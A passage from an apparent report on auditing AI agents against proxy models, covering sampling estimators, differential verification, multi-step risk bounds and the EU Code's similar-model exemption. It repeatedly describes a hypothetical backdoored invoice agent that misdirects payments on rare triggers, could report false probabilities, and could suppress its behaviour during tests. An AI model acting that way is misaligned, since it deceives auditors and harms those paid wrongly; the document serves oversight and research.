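| Grid with a wall | 5 | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
| Grid with a wall | 200 | 8.81 | 0.431 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 121 | 138 | 113 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 200 | 121 | 185 | 55 | 24 |

Running the agent itself repeats much of what the log already covers, so designed runs have the largest advantage over it when there are few new runs. Li and colleagues also used recorded Waymo traffic in a driving simulator. With 1,000 logged runs and 50 new ones, their method's typical error was about half that of running the agent itself.

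The invoice agent would still pass, because its actions don't influence which invoice comes next and so can't make triggers arrive more often. The method also assumes that the auditor knows the agent's action probabilities in every state. An auditor who knew them for trigger states would already know about the wrong payments, and a divergent agent could report false probabilities. Finally, the method estimates only an average return, and Li and colleagues leave estimating unusually bad returns to future work.

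### Comparing two networks over a whole region

A test checks one input, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. If f is the agent's network and f̂ the proxy's, there are two common statements to prove about a region X:

- ε-equivalence: the outputs f(x) and f̂(x) differ by less than ε for every x in X.
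- Top-1 equivalence: f and f̂ give their highest score to the same action for every x in X.

Top-1 equivalence means that the disagreement rate on X is zero, so the proxy's top choice matches the agent's even on rare triggers in X. If X includes every state the proxy can reach, the equivalence extends to whole runs, and anything proved about the proxy's runs also holds for the agent's.

Trying to prove ε-equivalence by comparing the two networks' output ranges gives poor bounds on their difference. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x, for x between 0 and 1. The outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 2.1, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 2.1, although the true difference never exceeds 0.1.

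Differential verification avoids this by following the difference through both networks, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer are x in one network and y in the other, and the layer computes wx + b in one and ŵy + b̂ in the other, the outputs differ by

w(x − y) + (w − ŵ)y + (b − b̂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add this layer's contribution. Most layers in these networks end by applying ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After ReLU, the difference is not always linear, so the method computes upper and lower limits for it. If the final limits are too wide, the method splits the region in half and tries again on each half. In an example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tracking the difference directly proves that two identical copies of a network never differ, while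 analysing each copy separately does not.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) developed the approach to check how faithfully a compressed network mimics the original, which is close to an auditor's question about a distilled proxy. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) made it faster. For ε-equivalence, the 2024 tool's median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier.

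Networks with close scores can still choose different actions. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between two networks' scores does not help to prove top-1 equivalence. Top-1 equivalence is also usually false over a large region, because compressing a network changes its behaviour somewhere. They therefore propose a weaker property, that the other network makes the same choice wherever the reference network is at least δ confident. A confidence of δ means that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. If no score differs by more than 1 between the networks, a lead of 2.2 can't be reversed.

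An auditor would use the proxy as the reference and try to prove that the agent pays the same account whenever the proxy is at least 99% confident. This is false for the invoice agent, because in a trigger state the proxy still pays the right account with certainty while the agent pays a different one. A successful search would return a trigger as a counterexample, however rare, and change the verdict. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that either certifies that two networks are equivalent or finds a counterexample. It can also construct the whole region in which they differ by more than a tolerance, which would give the auditor a complete map of the trigger states.

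### How far verification reaches

The main obstacle is computation. Comparing two networks is as hard in the worst case as verifying one. Others had shown this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence. Their tool can run out of time before it reaches an answer, which leaves the auditor with neither a certificate nor evidence of a difference. An agent could be designed to be hard to verify, for instance with a trigger that depends on a cryptographic function.

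Marzari and colleagues distinguish three questions about a single policy: whether it can choose an unsafe action in a given region, whether a run can reach an unsafe state, and which states lead to unsafe actions. Methods for single decisions are the most mature. For whole runs, the bounds get looser with each step, and the field has no standard benchmarks.

Listing all unsafe states is harder than finding one. On a small aircraft-collision benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. For a spacecraft-landing policy whose state is only eight numbers, the approximate methods found about 75% in 12 to 85 seconds, and the trigger could be in the quarter they missed.

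A real invoice agent would read long documents with a language model. The attention mechanism in such models violates many verifiers' assumption that a network is made up of linear pieces. Memory adds another difficulty, because the region must include every memory that a real history can produce. If it also includes impossible memories, the verifier may report differences that can never occur. If the auditor leaves out a kind of history, an agent can diverge there without contradicting the proof.

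### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps. To send money to a fraudster, the agent might have to accept false bank details, skip a confirming phone call, approve a payment above its limit, and release it. An auditor can prepare the state before each step, or milestone, and test the agent from there. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what such tests prove if the agent never succeeds in any of them.

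The upper bound on the probability of completing the task depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose the task has two milestones with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the agent gets three attempts, each at one milestone. If a failure sends it back to the start, it has to succeed at attempts 1 and 2 or at attempts 2 and 3, so the probability of completing the task is at most 2p₁p₂. If the agent keeps its progress, it can also succeed at attempts 1 and 3, so the bound is 3p₁p₂.

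In general, suppose that checkpoints divide k milestones into a segments and a failure erases only the progress within the current segment. The probability of completing the task within B attempts is then at most

C(B − k + a, a) · p₁p₂ … p_k,

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. For four milestones, the factor is B − 3 if every failure erases everything, and C(B, 4) if the agent keeps all its progress.

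Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. If the success probability at each milestone were 8.8%, the chance of 40 failures would be 2.5%. With 97.5% confidence, the product of the four probabilities is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. The chance of completing the task stays below 1% if B − 3 is at most 166, which allows 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts by an exact calculation.

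The gap widens with the number of attempts. Certifying a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erases all of the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

The invoice agent's ordinary error takes only one step, so the limit is Bp₁ and the method adds nothing to a count of clean tests. The method could change the verdict on the four-step fraud, where the agent's edits to a supplier's record would survive a failed attempt. If other progress persists too, the certificate from forty clean tests covers only ten attempts, or a tenth of a day's work at one attempt per invoice.

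The certificate also assumes that the success rates in the tests remain upper limits in use, regardless of what happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause breaks this assumption. Suppose a switch is on in 8.8% of runs, and the agent succeeds at every milestone, but only when the switch is on. Testing each milestone separately from a fresh start would show a success rate of 8.8%, as in the calculation above. But the agent would complete all four milestones in 8.8% of runs instead of 0.006%. If the agent kept the switch off during tests, it would show no successes, however many tests were run.

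### From failures to disagreements

An auditor can use some of these methods to measure how often an agent and a proxy disagree by redefining the target event. For importance sampling and learned failure predictors, a failure becomes any input on which the two choose different actions. For multilevel splitting, the score becomes the agent's highest score for any account other than the one the proxy would pay, minus the agent's score for the proxy's account. For tail forecasting, the auditor uses the probability that the agent chooses a different account from the proxy.

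Searching for disagreements doesn't require anyone to label payments as right or wrong, but it may find mostly harmless differences. Suppose the proxy holds every invoice from a new supplier, 1% of the total, while the agent pays them correctly. If the triggers are all among the other invoices, only about one disagreement in 100 is a wrong payment. Most of the search effort would go to invoices from new suppliers, so the auditor should exclude known harmless differences or weight each disagreement by the money at stake.

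## When rules let one model stand in for another

The European Union has set conditions under which a company may rely on an assessment of one model for another. None of them requires an estimate of how often the two models behave differently.

The rule comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, meaning harm that could affect a whole society or market. Signatories must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Wrong payments by an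 invoice agent are far below that scale, but the example can still illustrate what the conditions would miss.

### The conditions

In the Code, the proxy is called a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, a model can be a safe reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models.
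2. The company has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes this only if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Under Appendix 2.2, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

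1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
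3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

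A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the chapter. The new model also doesn't have to be derived from the reference. An older template by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a section on "safely derived models", but the final rule is based on similarity between the models.

A model that relied on the exemptions probably can't become a reference itself, because the Code treats the exempted parts of its full assessment as still incomplete. Without such a limit, small increases in risk could compound. If each version could be 2% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 22% riskier than the original, fully assessed model.

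### What the status saves a company

The Code attaches four exemptions to the status:

- Independent outside evaluators do not have to test the model for that risk before release (Appendix 3.5).
- The company does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release to study that risk. This access would otherwise include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
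- If the model has the status for every identified risk, the company does not have to update its Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6).
- The company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2). If all its models have the status, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

All four reduce outside scrutiny. The AI Office still receives a Model Report, in which the company must justify how both sets of conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes models exempt from outside testing as "already proven comparably safe". The Code does not require proof, since a company can rely on benchmarks and its own reasonable judgement.

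None of the four exemptions covers the company's own evaluations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, goes further by allowing "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a similar model stays within established bounds. Under the template, the company still carries out full assessments for any risk where similarity has not been shown.

### What the conditions measure

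| Condition for the new model | Closest criterion | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different risk scenario | The list of harms in value equivalence | Harms that nobody foresaw |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Average outcomes on a chosen set of tasks | Rare failures, and different errors with the same total |
| No known difference that raises the risk | Agreement on causes, without an intervention to test it | Unknown changes from training, and planted triggers |

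The first condition depends on the company's judgement. The company has to identify the new model's risks before making that judgement, which is a real safeguard, but the people who overlooked a harm in the reference model may overlook it again.

Benchmark scores are easier to check, but if two models each answer 80% of 500 questions correctly, there could still be as many as 200 that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The scores are also imprecise. If the models' errors are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. The Code does not specify how large a "negligible" margin is.

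The benchmark condition is one-sided, which suits tests where a higher score means more danger, such as a test of knowledge about pathogens, but works badly for reliability. If a benchmark counts correct payments, an invoice agent that misdirects one payment in ten scores 90% against its proxy's 100% and still meets the condition. To catch this, the company would have to count errors instead. Even then, a benchmark of 500 invoices would probably contain no trigger.

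The third condition assumes that models built alike will behave alike. Further training can change a model's behaviour without changing its architecture. An auditor could test the assumption by checking agreement under intervention, but the Code does not require this. The condition also covers only differences that the company knows about, so a company that looks less closely can meet it more easily. The safety margin should then be wider, although the Code doesn't specify by how much.

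The Code provides for correction after release. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report, so if the new model fails in use, its developer may have to reconsider the reference model too.

### The rule in 2026

The conditions appear to be unchanged since 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still offers the Code published on 10 July 2025 and announces no revision. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal interpretation of another part of the chapter, which covers who inside a company manages risk.

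Enforcement has changed more, because since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

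Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta is not on the list. There seems to be no public example of a company relying on the similar-model status, but outsiders might not find out if one did, because the company would send its justification to the AI Office and the status removes the duty to publish a summary.

### When companies test again

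Companies also have their own rules for when a new version needs fresh tests. Some early rules used effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new evaluations after a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for them after a sixfold increase.

Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. In August 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4.1 and reported that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. Its policy therefore did not require a new comprehensive assessment, but Anthropic ran some of the tests anyway. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) has since reached version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, so the 2025 threshold may no longer apply.

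A numerical threshold on training compute is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how a model's behaviour has changed. A short round of fine-tuning could plant a trigger while barely adding to the total compute.

Other thresholds depend on judgement, such as whether a version has meaningful new capabilities (Gemini 3.8 Flash) or could materially change the risk (GPT-5.5 Pro). Because these thresholds aren't numerical, outsiders can't tell how large a change would have led to new tests.

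Another approach is to run inexpensive tests on every version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI runs a set of automated tests before deploying any model that its framework covers. METR's template suggests automated tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before the model gets new tools or more people inside the company can use it. The last two are useful because new tools can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

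Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses earlier models as evidence, but not as a substitute for new tests. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers, and experience with earlier models is one of four claims supporting that argument. The others concern deliberately adversarial training experiments, how Anthropic trained the covered models, and an alignment assessment.

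One of the covered models, Model 2, was an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff already used it heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The risk report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with smaller predecessors would be misleading.

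Companies may also compare a new model with competitors' models to estimate how much risk it adds to what is already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from a research institute on AI governance, names six companies whose frameworks indicate that they consider this: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This standard is much weaker than the EU's because the competitor's model does not have to be safe. If several companies use each other's models as the baseline, each can add a little risk and the total can keep rising.

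### Arguments for and against the shortcut

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the rule with a company that trains three sizes of a model, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort goes into Opus and the others need little extra work. Campos, who founded the risk-management organization SaferAI, presents this as a way to keep the Code focused on the frontier. The example suits the rule well because Opus, the reference model, is the most capable of the three.

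Repeating every assessment would also be slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and a public call for outside evaluators can take another 20. If the two periods do not overlap, they add eight weeks to a release. For a minor update, the new results might not be informative. The 500-question benchmark above is too imprecise to detect a true difference of one percentage point between two versions.

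Samwald and colleagues include the principle that companies don't need to repeat assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks. Regulators' time is limited too. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5–15 providers would face these obligations. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years, and asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A unit of that size would struggle to examine every minor version in depth.

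The main argument against the shortcut is that a small update can change behaviour considerably, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 reacted much more strongly to signs of a test than version 5.1 did. An auditor who relied on tests of the older version would not have expected this.

Critics also object to how much the companies decide for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes results hard to compare. It adds that evaluations have focused on standard public releases and covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes, less consistently. Two versions of a model might therefore look equally safe in the public product but differ in what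 they let approved users do.

The companies' own frameworks are a weak basis for so much discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve of them with established risk-management practice. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies don't have to disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. For the similar-model rule, this could mean publishing which reference model a company used, which benchmarks it ran and how wide a margin it allowed.
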